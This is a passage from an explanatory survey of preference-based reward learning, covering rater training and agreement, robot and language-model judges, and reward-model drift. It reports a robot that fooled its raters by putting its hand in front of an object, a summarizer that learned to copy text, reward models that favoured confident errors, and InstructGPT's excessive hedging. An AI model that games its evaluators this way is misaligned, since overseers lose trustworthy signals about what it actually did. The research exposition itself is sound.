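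A reward that depends on the past can cause problems in training. Suppose the robot spills the mug's water in 30% of attempts, and the reward model scores the whole video, giving 10 for delivering water and 0 for delivering an empty mug. Training usually relies on a *value function*, a second network that predicts how much reward is still to come. If the value function receives only the current frame, an upright mug looks the same whether it is full or empty, so the best prediction is the average, 7. Even though the robot then puts the mug down in exactly the same way each time, the reward is either 3 higher or 7 lower than predicted.

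The tipping itself may go unpenalized. Many algorithms, including the one that Kim and colleagues used, evaluate an action largely by the value of the state that follows, and the prediction returns to 7 once the mug is upright again.

The policy can't respond properly either. Suppose that going back to the tap reduces the reward by 2 and always ends with a full mug, for a total of 8. A robot that remembers whether there was a spill goes back only when it needs to and earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 8 = 9.4 on average. A robot without memory has to do the same thing every time, so its best option is to refill every mug, including the full ones, and earn 8. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) notes that when the reward depends on the whole trajectory, the best policy may have to depend on the past as well.

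Early and colleagues demonstrated the problem in simulation. In one of their five tasks, an agent has to collect a key before a treasure is worth anything, but the agent's state contains only its position. Agents that received the true reward without the hidden information did poorly, so a better reward model would not have helped them.

### Remedies

One remedy is to remove the dependence before the reward reaches the policy. *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Fang and colleagues, 2024) does this for rewards that depend on what happens later in a clip. Its reward model scores a step using what followed, and the program then averages that score over the likely futures from that step. If a gamble is worth 5 when it succeeds and −5 when it fails, and it succeeds one time in ten, its reward is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4. This makes sense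 because a robot can't know the outcome when it chooses. Averaging over possible pasts would be less useful, because it would give every upright mug a reward of 7 and discard information that the robot could have remembered.

Early and colleagues enlarged the state instead. Their reward model is a recurrent network whose memory consists of two numbers, and they add these numbers to the agent's observations. The enlarged state contains everything the reward depends on, so the reward is Markovian again. Agents trained with the best version did nearly as well as agents given the true reward and the true hidden information, and better on two of the five tasks. However, the reward model learned from synthetic scores for whole trajectories, not from human comparisons.

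A *reward machine* does something similar with explicit stages, such as "no key yet" and "has the key". Events move the task from one stage to the next, and the reward depends on the stage. The policy can receive the stage as an extra input. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds such machines from task descriptions in ordinary language and recognises the events in images, including images of a robot arm. If RM-VLM mislabels an image, the machine can move to the wrong stage and the policy learns from the wrong rewards. *RLAF* (2025) uses stages to produce comparisons, preferring the clip in which the agent has completed more subtasks.

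The policy can also have its own memory. Kim and colleagues tried a minimal version, giving the policy and value function the previous step's predicted reward as an extra input. Scores fell from 49 to 38 in the maze and from 84 to 77 for the moving robots. They attribute the drop to settings suited to a policy without memory, though a single number also captures very little about 100 steps.

Robot foundation models have since gained much richer memories. In *MEM* (2026), models without memory struggled with tasks such as counting the scoops of coffee they had put in a machine. *Dual-Stream Memory for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compresses the history into a short running summary and retrieves earlier images when the policy needs them. It succeeded in 62.5% of attempts at four tasks on a real robot, compared with 37.5% for the baseline policy. The largest gains came on repeated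 actions, where the robot has to track its progress. In *HeLM* (2026), one model watches for events and records them as text, so the robot's history takes much the same form as a chatbot's. A second model carries out the commands that follow from those notes.

These results show that memory helps robots act, but they are only indirect evidence about training on a learned reward, where the value function also needs the history. Yet *ViVa* (2026), a value model for robot reinforcement learning, predicts future reward from the current camera images and joint readings. It also learns to predict the robot's next movements, which helps with motion but gives no information about a spill from a minute ago.

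Reward models based on images have the same limitation. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) can give identical images the same reward even when something important is out of sight. The researchers say this rarely matters in their simulated tasks, where two cameras usually show the whole scene, and that a reward model with memory or access to the full trajectory would avoid it. Robometer, a reward model for many robots and tasks, does use past frames. A policy trained on such a reward must remember just as far back. *VPWEM* (2026) points out that many robot policies see only a short window of recent observations. Like a policy with no memory, they have no record of a spill that happened before the window began.

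## Human raters and how much they know

A reward model can learn to penalise a spill only if some rater noticed one. Noticing seemed easy in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues wanted people without expertise to be able to teach the system. Their contractors worked from a sentence or two about each task. They didn't need to know anything about robots as long as they could see the outcome, such as whether a robot moved to the right or a spaceship got shot, though the instructions warned raters that they would often have to answer "can't tell" about the pendulum because it had gone off the side of the screen.

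### A hand in front of the object

Raters couldn't always tell from video whether a robot had done its task. OpenAI's June 2017 post describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It learned instead to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The researchers solved this problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth.

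An expert could have made the same mistake, since the video lacked the necessary information. Better raters help when people can see the evidence but misjudge it. That is the more common problem in text, where the rater can read every word of the output.

### Raters who liked copying

In the 2019 summarisation experiments by Ziegler and colleagues, raters preferred the trained GPT-2 model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. The model had learned to copy rather than to summarise better than people. In its summaries, 71% of the sentences for Reddit and 98% for news came word for word from the source. Raters preferred the output of a program that printed the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summaries 97% of the time for Reddit and 89% for news, and to the trained model's summaries 55% and 60% of the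 time.

One of the researchers' two explanations is that copying is the easiest way to be accurate. They had told raters to mark down summaries containing information that wasn't in the text, but they hadn't mentioned copying. The original model sometimes copied, and because those summaries were accurate, training reinforced the copying. The researchers checked 30 of the copying model's summaries from each dataset themselves, and found that 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries contained only statements supported by the text. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. That model paraphrased badly, often swapping names or combining sentences in ways that made them false.

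But accuracy doesn't explain why raters preferred copied sentences to the human-written summaries, because the researchers found those summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. The researchers' other explanation is that raters wanted to work quickly. Checking whether a sentence appears in the source is much faster than deciding whether a summary captures the point. OpenAI describes the shortcut as "if the summary copies, then select it". This explanation is an inference from the raters' choices, but it fits the success of the three-sentence program.

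The team's way of collecting labels made such a shortcut hard to catch. The labelling company, Scale AI, typically had about 30 minutes to return an answer. It tested its freelancers by mixing in questions on which several trusted raters had agreed. But those questions contained text from the original model, so freelancers could tell them from the real ones as training changed the policy. By the time the company identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers could already be in the reward model's training data.

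Another sign of a problem was that the raters agreed with the authors more often than chance, but much less often than the authors agreed with each other. Two of the authors agreed about 60% of the time, while two people guessing at random among the four options would agree 25% of the time. The main text of the paper gives agreement between authors and raters as 38% on the sentiment task and 46% on Reddit summaries. A table in the appendix assigns those two figures to pairs of raters, and gives 44% and 38% for an author and a rater.

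### Training the raters

Stiennon and colleagues began their 2020 project by comparing many summaries themselves. They discussed disagreements with a few hired raters before writing instructions for everyone else. New raters went through paid training, where they were sometimes shown immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They paid by the hour, so raters no longer earned more by rushing.

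The researchers also changed the task. Before seeing the Reddit post, a rater wrote down what each summary seemed to say. This exposed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would have missed. It also made raters think about a summary's meaning before they could check it for copied sentences. Between 10% and 20% of the questions each rater answered came from a shared pool, which let the researchers compare raters and show them where they differed. Raters could ask questions in a shared chat room, at office hours or occasionally on video calls. The researchers fired the lowest performers.

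When comparing summaries from one model, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Given the margins of error, these rates are about the same. Agreement ranged from about 65% to 85%, depending on the difficulty of the pair and the skill of the rater.

Under the improved process, copying the opening sentences of Reddit posts did poorly, unlike in 2019. On news articles, raters still preferred the first three sentences to the human-written summaries, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked. The 2019 raters may therefore have been less mistaken about news than the researchers had thought. The Reddit result doesn't isolate the effect of rater training, because the researchers had also removed very short human-written summaries, which tended to be poor.

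In a forum discussion of *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, one commenter objects that the same raters appear to have supplied the training data and judged the final summaries. The 2019 style tests had a similar weakness. In the summarization project, though, researchers agreed with raters on 73% of the final judgments, so the raters weren't the only people who liked the summaries. The commenter adds that working closely with raters was already known to be good practice, but that other researchers mostly lacked the time and money for it.

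### Choosing raters for a chatbot

Raters can check a summary against its source, but users ask chatbots about almost anything. To select the contractors for InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues tested how well candidates recognised sensitive text, whether they ranked responses as the researchers did, and how well they answered delicate requests. The approximate cutoffs were 75% agreement on the first two tests and a score of 6 out of 7 on the third. The researchers also wanted a team that could spot offensive content about many groups. They couldn't legally hire by demographic criteria, so they asked candidates which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable judging content about.

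Bai and colleagues, at Anthropic, were much less strict. They guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also be good judges of its replies, so they spot-checked writing and did not filter raters by agreement. About 20 Mechanical Turk workers had produced roughly 80% of the early data, and the researchers chose their regular team from that group. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

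The agreement rates from these projects are hard to compare directly, because guessing gives 25% with four options and 50% with two. A simple correction is

$$\frac{\text{agreement} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement. The table applies it to the four projects, using the appendix figures for 2019. The results are approximate, partly because the projects handled ties differently.

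| Project | People compared | Agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Author and rater | 38% | 0.17 |
| | Two authors | 61% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Researcher and rater | 77% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 0.46 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, user requests | Two screened raters | 73% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened raters | 77% | 0.55 |
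| Bai and colleagues, conversations | Researcher and rater | 63% | 0.26 |

Agreement among researchers hardly changed between 2019 and 2020, while agreement between researchers and raters tripled. This suggests that the 2020 procedures worked, and that the summaries hadn't simply become easier to judge. More surprisingly, in the InstructGPT study, the unscreened raters hired separately to test the finished models agreed with each other more often than the screened raters did. Screening therefore doesn't seem to have been necessary for agreement.

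The low agreement between Anthropic's raters and its researchers apparently did little damage. The largest reward model, trained on the raters' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did. That makes sense if raters make different mistakes, because a model trained on thousands of choices can average them out.

Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most raters share. Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful" but didn't expect them to check many facts, and raters often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. The researchers also wrote a test in which someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply the assistant says it doesn't know, and in the other it gives a confident explanation with several errors, including that there are 270 electors in all (there are 538, and 270 is the number needed to win). The reward models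 scored the confident reply much higher. They had been trained only on replies written by models, so this human-written one was unlike their training data, but it is also the kind of answer that a rater in a hurry would like.

Instructions can produce shared errors too. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged so much because they told their raters to reward humility about what the model didn't know. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

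### Paying for expertise

The InstructGPT raters were generally told to skip requests that required expertise they lacked. Skipping them avoids bad labels but leaves the model without feedback on those requests. As models improved, more of their answers became hard for a layperson to judge. A rater who can't follow two proofs will probably pick the better-written one.

According to Lambert, professional workforces were producing the preference data for the most popular language models by 2026. Companies that wanted raters for mathematics or programming had to book them weeks ahead. A small contract cost about $500,000 and might run for six weeks. The early batches were used partly to calibrate the raters and were more likely to be thrown away. Developers also pay people to write new prompts and to work on tasks at the limit of what models can do. The split between human and model-generated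 preference data for the newest models is not public.

Experts don't always agree either. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) reviews earlier research on judging summaries, some of which found no correlation between crowd workers' and experts' ratings. Even the experts needed meetings to settle their differences before their ratings became reliable.

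Some robotics researchers also rely on specialists. For *HAMSTER* (2025), five robot-learning researchers looked at paths drawn on a picture of a scene and ranked four methods by how likely the robot was to succeed. The team chose them because they knew which kinds of path tend to work. Unlike the raters in 2017, they had to predict an outcome they couldn't see, though their predictions can be tested by letting a robot follow the paths.

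### What a robot video leaves out

Expertise helps less when the recording doesn't contain the evidence, and force is the clearest example. The three raters in *R2S-Eval* (2026) compared videos of robots on four criteria, including "Force / Effort Control", using only what the videos showed. A video can show a robot crushing a paper cup, but not whether it is gripping a steel cup gently or with ten times the necessary force. The 2017 clips similarly didn't show torque.

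Raters can also miss things that the camera did record. In *WorldPhy* (2026), four people with robotics experience checked about 2,000 AI-generated robot videos for violations of physics. The paper notes that a violation can be brief and take up only a small part of the picture. A rater watching whether a cup reaches the shelf may not notice a finger passing through its handle.

Risk is even harder to judge, because it concerns what could have happened. From the front, a robot's elbow passing one centimetre behind a wine glass may look the same as one passing twenty centimetres behind it. Even a perfect view of one attempt reveals little about how often things go wrong. If a policy breaks a glass in one attempt out of 20, a rater who watches a single attempt has a 95% chance of seeing nothing break, and a rater who watches ten still has about a 60% chance.

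Some researchers ask for such judgments anyway. In *Hand-centric Human-to-Robot Trajectory Transfer from Video Demonstrations via Object Category-agnostic Temporal Localization* (2026), ten people compared clips of robots trained in a new way with clips of robots that a person was steering remotely. They were asked to consider the "stability, safety, and repeatability" of the movements. All the clips showed successful attempts. Participants favoured the new method in about 70% of comparisons, or 80% without ties. This is good evidence that its movements looked better, but a single successful clip can't show whether the robot can repeat a movement.

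Raters care about how a movement looks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots, with each clip's true total reward shown on screen to help with close calls. Most of them still preferred the clip with the lower total when the other looked clumsy or indirect. A clumsy movement may well be worse in ways that the task's reward ignores, or it may be safe and only look odd, and raters often can't tell which from the video alone.

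The same kind of display could give raters some of the missing information. Next to the video, engineers could show the grip force or the smallest distance between the arm and any obstacle. Like the white lines used in 2017, this would improve the evidence without requiring better raters.

The person operating the robot might also know more than an onlooker. An operator may remember that the arm nearly stalled, or that the same grasp failed twice before the recording started. But operators might favour movements that resemble their own, and those who steer a robot by remote control may not feel its forces. None of these studies can show which group judges better, because none has both groups judge the same clips. A useful test would do that and then check whose choices better predicted failures when the robot repeated the task.

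### Agreement about robots

The three raters in *R2S-Eval* judged 200 pairs of videos in each of two settings and were unanimous on 78.5% and 80% of them. When they split two to one, one of the three possible pairs of raters still agreed. Two raters chosen at random therefore agreed on about 86% of comparisons, more than in any of the text projects above.

That comparison somewhat overstates how well raters agree about robots. In a third of the video pairs, one robot succeeded and the other failed, which usually makes the choice easy. If the raters were unanimous on all of those, they were unanimous on about 68% to 70% of the rest, and any two raters agreed on about 79%, which is still respectable. But agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, since they could all think a grip looks gentle when it isn't.

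Asking raters a more specific question can help them. In *Grana* (2026), 12 people annotated 100 recordings of robots in several ways, and two reviewers checked whether each annotation followed the rules. When annotators gave numerical scores directly, 76% of the annotations passed without revision. When they only marked where one subtask ended and the next began, 96% passed, and the work took 1.1 minutes per minute of video instead of 2.6. However, simple rules are easier to follow, and marking subtasks records less about how well the robot moved.

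### Error or a difference in values

When two raters disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or they may want different things. The usual training formula, the Bradley–Terry model, can't distinguish these cases. If 60 out of 100 raters prefer reply A to reply B, it scores A higher by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$, whether every rater slightly favours A and picks B 40% of the time by accident, or 60 people firmly want A and 40 firmly want B. Giving everyone A is right in the first case, but in the second it disappoints the same 40 people every time.

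Researchers could tell the two cases apart by asking each person the same question again after they had forgotten their first answer. People who choose A with probability 0.6 would repeat their own answer only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time, while people with firm views would always repeat theirs. Preference datasets rarely contain such repeats. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one answer per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same to save money.

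There is some evidence that error caused part of the disagreement. When the researchers on the 2020 project discussed their comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which suggests that they had overlooked things or applied the same criteria differently, though discussion can also lead people to give in to a persuasive colleague. Taking the majority answer of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as expected if some of the disagreement was random.

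Many disagreements may mean that the two options are about equally good. Gooding and Mansoor describe one comparison in which both summaries were about whether a traveller should revisit childhood places or see new ones, and 22 raters split 11 to 11. They trained reward models on four sets of 2,000 comparisons from the 2020 data. The model trained on the comparisons with the least agreement was clearly the least accurate. But the most accurate model was trained on a mixture of agreement levels, not on the comparisons with the most agreement, which teach a model only about obvious differences. The 2020 team similarly found that leaving out raters with poor agreement didn't improve the reward model.

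Differences in values are harder to dismiss when raters judge what a chatbot should say about religion or politics. Ouyang and colleagues warn that following the average rater may be wrong when a text mainly affects a minority group, whose members' views may deserve more weight. Their raters were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Stiennon and colleagues, who had worked hard to make raters agree with them, likewise say that researchers' answers shouldn't be the standard for questions on which people's values differ.

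The InstructGPT team tested whether their reward models had learned the tastes of particular raters. They divided the raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The models predicted the fifth group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on, so individual tastes made only a small difference. But all the raters had followed the same instructions and passed the same screening, which favoured people who ranked responses as the researchers did. We can therefore learn little from the test about how much the public would disagree.

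Better instructions and a clearer view can reduce raters' mistakes, but raters can still disagree about whether a kitchen robot should work quickly or quietly. Ouyang and colleagues suggest training models that can adapt to the preferences of different groups, but note that such models could still affect people outside the group that chose them. For example, a robot that moves fast to suit its owner may share the kitchen with a small child.

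## Scripts and models as judges

Researchers often replace human raters with software, which produces *synthetic preferences*. In a simulator, a short script can pick the clip with more true reward, as in the 2017 experiments. Where no such reward exists, a large pretrained model can take an instruction such as "open the drawer", compare two attempts, and pick one. Using a model means nobody has to write a reward function, but the model can pick the wrong attempt, whereas a script's choices always match the reward function it was given.

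### Scripts and repeatable experiments

Scripts saved robot researchers many hours of human labeling. In *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a script supplied up to 20,000 labels per run on robot-arm tasks, and each result came from ten runs. Ten runs of that size need 200,000 labels, which a script produces almost instantly but which would take about 200 hours at the pace of the 2017 contractors.

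In much of the work after 2017, scripts were the only raters. Lee and colleagues thought it unrealistic for a rater never to make mistakes, so they built a benchmark around a script with five possible flaws and tested the flaws one at a time.

| Simulated rater | How it differs from always picking the larger sum |
|---|---|
| Noisy | Follows the Bradley–Terry formula, so it often gets close calls wrong |
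| Mistaken | Gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however clear the difference |
| Short-sighted | Gives less weight to the earlier steps of a clip |
| Skipping | Declines to answer if neither clip is good enough |
| Tying | Calls a tie if the sums are close |

The short-sighted rater multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 once for every step that follows it. In a 50-step clip, the last ten steps carry about 65% of the weight.

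The benchmark has four tasks: walking on two legs, walking on four, pressing a button with a robot arm, and sweeping a puck into a hole with a robot arm. Lee and colleagues compared an updated version of the 2017 method with PEBBLE, a newer method that reuses old experience after rescoring it with the latest reward model. PEBBLE did better on most tasks. Both methods learned fairly well from correct labels, but often did badly with the noisy and mistaken raters. Lee and colleagues also tried the 2017 remedy of assuming that 10% of answers are random on the two-legged walker, where it barely helped.

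Ties and skipped questions did no such damage. On the four-legged robot, raters who could call ties or skip questions were even more useful than a perfect rater who always had to choose. Choosing questions by disagreement has a mixed record, but on this robot PEBBLE learned more from pairs on which its reward models disagreed than from random pairs, even though the rater who could call ties did so more often on the pairs chosen by disagreement.

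### What a script leaves out

The simulated flaws are simpler than those of real raters. None of these scripts makes errors like rewarding a paddle for hitting the ball when only points matter, or mistaking a hand in front of an object for a grasp. The scripts also judge by summed reward, as both learning methods assume raters do. If people judge by regret instead, this kind of experiment can't reveal the mismatch.

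There is a larger gap between the reward function and what people want. *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences* (Merk, Geles and colleagues, 2025) found that a hand-written reward for drone stunts agreed with human judgment only 60.7% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. A script based on that reward would label about 39% of the pairs differently from a person, and would give the same labels every time.

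Merk and colleagues nevertheless use the hand-written reward as their main measure of success. Their method achieved 88.4% of the performance of training on that reward directly, compared with 55.2% for a standard preference method. This is good evidence that the method learns efficiently from comparisons, but weak evidence that people would like the flying. Research that relies mostly on scripts has the same limitation. It can show how well an algorithm recovers a known reward, but it provides little evidence about how people judge or whether they would be satisfied with the result.

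### Language models as raters

Text has no simulator with a true reward, so a script can label only special cases. In Lambert's example, a program prompts a model for a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence starts with the letter *g*, then prompts it again without mentioning the letter. The program marks the first poem as the better answer to the full request. Nobody has to read either poem, but the label reflects only the constraint, not the quality of the verse.

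For broader judgments, researchers turned to language models. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the human labels for harmlessness with a short list of written principles. Training had two stages:

1. The model answered requests designed to provoke harmful replies, criticised its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrote them. It then learned to imitate the rewritten answers.
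2. The trained model wrote two replies to each request. A second model read both, along with a principle, and judged which reply followed it better. A reward model learned from these judgments, and reinforcement learning followed as usual.

The second model's label recorded the probability it gave each reply, such as (0.8, 0.2), instead of a single choice such as (1, 0). The usual cross-entropy loss accepts these labels without any change. The reward model learned from about 183,000 of these comparisons, together with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness. At a given level of helpfulness, people found the resulting assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. It was also less evasive and more often explained why it objected to a request. People still decided what counted as harmful, but by writing principles instead of labelling pairs.

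Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared human and AI labels more directly in *RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained one summarisation model on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2. Human judges preferred the model trained on human labels to an imitation-trained model 73% of the time, and the model trained on AI labels 71% of the time. When judges compared the two directly, they preferred each 50% of the time. In a test of harmless dialogue, 88% of replies were harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels.

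By 2026 AI feedback was routine. According to Lambert, many teams new to the method avoid the work of collecting human data by relying entirely on AI feedback or ready-made reward models. Public human preference data is also scarce. As of 2026, no open model had been released with both its full set of this data and an account of how its developers collected it.

Model judges have biases of their own. They can favour an answer because of its position. When Lee, Phatale and colleagues reversed the order of the two options, their largest judge still picked the same position 18% of the time, and their smallest did so 56% of the time. They therefore asked every question in both orders and averaged the results. Judges can also favour longer answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues padded answers by repeating a list in different words.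 GPT-3.5 rated the padded answer as better in 91% of cases and GPT-4 in 9%, so a stronger judge can largely avoid this error. Other researchers have found that models tend to favour their own writing.

Lambert describes related biases in preference data generally, including a preference for long answers, certain formatting and agreement with the user. Since developers usually train chatbots on such data, a chatbot used as a judge may well have learned the same biases.

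### Judging robots from pictures

A *vision-language model* accepts images as well as text, so it can compare robot behaviour without access to the simulator's reward. In *RL-VLM-F*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) showed such a model two images from a robot's attempts at a task. They first asked it to describe each image and say whether the two differed in how well they achieved the goal. They then gave it its own description and asked whether the first image was better, the second was better, or there was no difference. They discarded the "no difference" answers and trained a reward model on the rest.

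The questions were worded the same way for all seven simulated tasks, apart from a short description of the goal. Google's Gemini-Pro judged six of the tasks, with a limit of 10,000 to 20,000 questions per task. It did poorly at judging cloth folding, so the researchers switched to GPT-4V for that task, with only 500 questions because of usage limits.

The resulting policies matched or outperformed those trained on labels from the true reward on every task except cloth folding. They did better at sweeping a cube into a hole. Wang and colleagues suspect that this was because the hand-written reward included a bonus for grasping the cube, which the task doesn't require. The judge's only instruction was to minimise the distance between the cube and the hole.

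Asking the model for a score between 0 and 1 worked worse than asking it to compare two attempts, on all seven tasks. For opening a drawer, most of the scores were probably 0, and the reward model learned to predict 0 for everything. A comparison can still distinguish two bad attempts that would both score 0.

The researchers report label accuracy only in charts. Correct labels outnumbered incorrect ones on every task, and accuracy generally rose with the difference in progress between the two images. They also made the images unusually easy to judge in the three robot-arm tasks by starting the gripper near the object, centring the camera on it and making the robot invisible. The method was meant for tasks where success is visible in the images, and a still image, like a single Atari frame, doesn't show movement.

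In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini slightly more information. Their method, PLARE, shows it the first, middle and last frames of two segments, again with a description before the verdict. It then trains the policy on the answers by contrastive preference learning, without a separate reward model. For each of four simulated arm tasks, they collected 10,000 labels on stored attempts, about half of which had succeeded. The table compares the results with those from training on correct labels.

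| Task | Gemini's labels that were correct | Success with Gemini's labels | Success with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 70% | 85% | 87% |
| Sweeping a puck into a hole | 69% | 66% | 84% |
| Sliding a plate into a goal | 81% | 59% | 57% |
| Opening a safe door | 70% | 71% | 85% |

Gemini was about equally accurate on the drawer, puck and door tasks, but its errors lowered performance by two percentage points on the drawer, 18 on the puck and 14 on the door. The share of wrong labels is therefore a poor predictor of how much performance drops. Some tasks may be less sensitive to errors, or the errors may have involved less important moments.

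PLARE averaged 70% across the four tasks, compared with 62% for the reward-model approach of RL-VLM-F. Both used the same labels, so the difference comes from the training method and doesn't show that three frames are better than one. Imitating all the stored attempts, good and bad, achieved 52%.

Luu and colleagues also ran tests on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a banana and open a drawer. They recorded 100 remote-controlled attempts and collected 1,000 labels. PLARE had the highest success rates of the methods tested, but these are rough estimates from ten trials per method.

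### Back to locomotion

Researchers have also tried model judges on locomotion, which is hard to judge from a few pictures because so much depends on speed and timing. In *LAPP*, Jian, Wei and colleagues (2025) gave the judge numbers instead, because they considered models such as GPT-4o weak at fine-grained video, as well as slow and expensive. For walking on flat ground, GPT-4o mini received logs of the commanded and actual velocity, the body's height and tilt, and which feet were touching the ground, and it compared five pairs of logs per query.

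The questions continued throughout training and cost $2.50 to $3 per policy. The larger GPT-4o would have cost $40 to $50. Jian and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, that 15% of the answers were random, which was slightly more cautious than the 2017 allowance.

Their policies learned from the sum of a hand-written reward and the learned one, so the method still needed a reward engineer. Adding the learned reward helped on several tasks. For two simulated robot hands, success rose from 92% to 99% at handling a kettle and from 91% to 97% at passing a ball. Instructions changed how a four-legged robot walked. It took 4.5 steps per second when the judge favoured quick steps, 1.7 when the judge favoured slow ones, and 2.8 without a judge.

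The simulated four-legged robot, which has 12 joints to the Hopper's three, learned to do a backflip. With the hand-written reward alone, it rotated by an average of 49 degrees at most. With the learned reward added, it completed the full 360 degrees and landed. Both versions had the same preparation, including practice at jumping, starts in mid-air and a lighter body during training. The difference between them came from the judge, but the robot also had that preparation to build on.

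Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *MAPL*, removed the hand-written reward. They asked GPT-5-mini three separate questions about each pair of logs, concerning how closely the robot followed the commanded velocity, how stable it was and how smoothly it moved. They asked each question several times and took the majority answer. To check the labels, they compared them with a hand-written expert reward on 100 pairs:

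| How they asked | Overall | Velocity | Stability | Smoothness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one overall verdict | 63% | – | – | – |
| LAPP's prompt | 68% | – | – | – |
| One prompt, three verdicts | – | 67% | 67% | 98% |
| Separate prompts, repeated | – | 88% | 76% | 98% |

The overall figures aren't directly comparable with the others, since an overall judgment also requires weighing one quality against another. Comparing the last two rows is fairer, and suggests that asking separate, repeated questions improves judgments of velocity.

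In simulation, MAPL's policies matched or beat those trained on the expert reward across flat ground, waves, stairs and obstacles when its reward model was trained on 500 pairs. LAPP's learned reward did not produce useful walking by itself, but it was not designed to be used alone.

MAPL scores each state by a weighted sum of the three qualities and rewards the policy for the *increase* in that score from one step to the next:

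$$r_t = \text{score}(s_t) - \text{score}(s_{t-1}).$$

Preference learning doesn't determine which score counts as zero, but this doesn't matter here because a constant added to every score cancels out. Using the scores directly as rewards worked much worse.

Chen and colleagues slightly overstate what MAPL does when they say it eliminates task-specific reward engineering, because they chose the weights by hand and raised the weight on smoothness for stairs and obstacles. For velocity, they prompt the model to compare actual with commanded velocity and prefer smaller deviations, a calculation that a script could do without error from the same logs. The model is more useful for qualities that are easier to name than to calculate, such as a natural trot.

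### Cheap labels, repeated mistakes

The case for model judges rests mainly on cost and scale. A program can send many questions at once, at any hour, and start a new task from one sentence of instructions. Each judgment isn't necessarily faster, since PLARE's 10,000 labels took about ten hours, almost the same pace as the 2017 contractors. The skill also seems fairly general. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues tested language models on a range of interactive tasks, both choosing actions themselves and producing rewards for another learner, and found them excellent at producing rewards without any task-specific training.

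The main danger is that one model repeats the same mistake thousands of times. A reward model can average out the differing mistakes of many people, but asking one model the same question repeatedly only reduces its inconsistency. In MAPL, a single answer per question eventually led to almost the same performance as a majority vote. If a judge reliably mistakes a gripper beside a cup for a gripper holding it, every vote will repeat the error, and the policy will learn to put its gripper beside cups. Judges from different developers might help, but only if they don't make the same mistakes.

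The accuracy figures for robot judges also call for caution, because RL-VLM-F, PLARE and MAPL all measure accuracy against a simulator's reward rather than human judgments. Where that reward is flawed, as it apparently was for the cube and the hole, a correct judgment can count as an error. The text studies are stronger on this point because people judged the final results.

Perception problems are harder to fix with better prompts. Three frames can miss a collision that happens between them, and adding frames wouldn't show force. Logs can record speed and contact exactly, but Jian and colleagues had to choose the variables by hand, since too many can confuse the judge and too few leave out the evidence. Some of these measurements may also be unavailable outside a simulator. For example, a real robot can log its arm's joint angles but may have no record of how much water is left in a mug.

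## Keeping the learned reward reliable as the policy changes

Whoever supplies the labels, a reward model learns from existing behaviour and is then used to score new behaviour. Suppose raters compare answers of 10 to 40 words, and within that range the longer answer is usually better. The reward model learns to score longer answers higher. Training then pushes the policy towards answers of 80 words and eventually 300. The scores keep rising, even though no rater has seen answers that long and most would dislike them. This is an example of *distribution shift*, where the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

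*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model can become unreliable as the policy changes, even with unlimited comparisons of the same kind, if it is too simple to represent people's preferences exactly. For example, if quality rises with length among short answers but falls with length among long ones, a reward model that can only fit a straight line needs a different line for each group.

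The endless Pong volleys of 2017 and the frozen reward models of 2018 were both examples of this problem, and the remedy in both cases was to keep collecting labels. But steady labeling can also hide a weak reward model. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers mostly test a learned reward on the policy trained alongside it. In their simulated experiments, such a reward could fail when used to train a new policy from scratch. How badly it failed depended on the reward model's design and the mix of trajectories used to train it. They recommend routinely testing learned rewards by training new policies on them.

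### Rescoring old experience

The 2017 system used algorithms that learn from the newest attempts and then discard them. *Off-policy* algorithms store old attempts and reuse them many times, so they need far less practice. But each stored step keeps the reward it originally received, even after the reward model changes. If an early version gave a forward stumble 2 points and later labels lowered the score to −1, the policy would keep learning from the 2.

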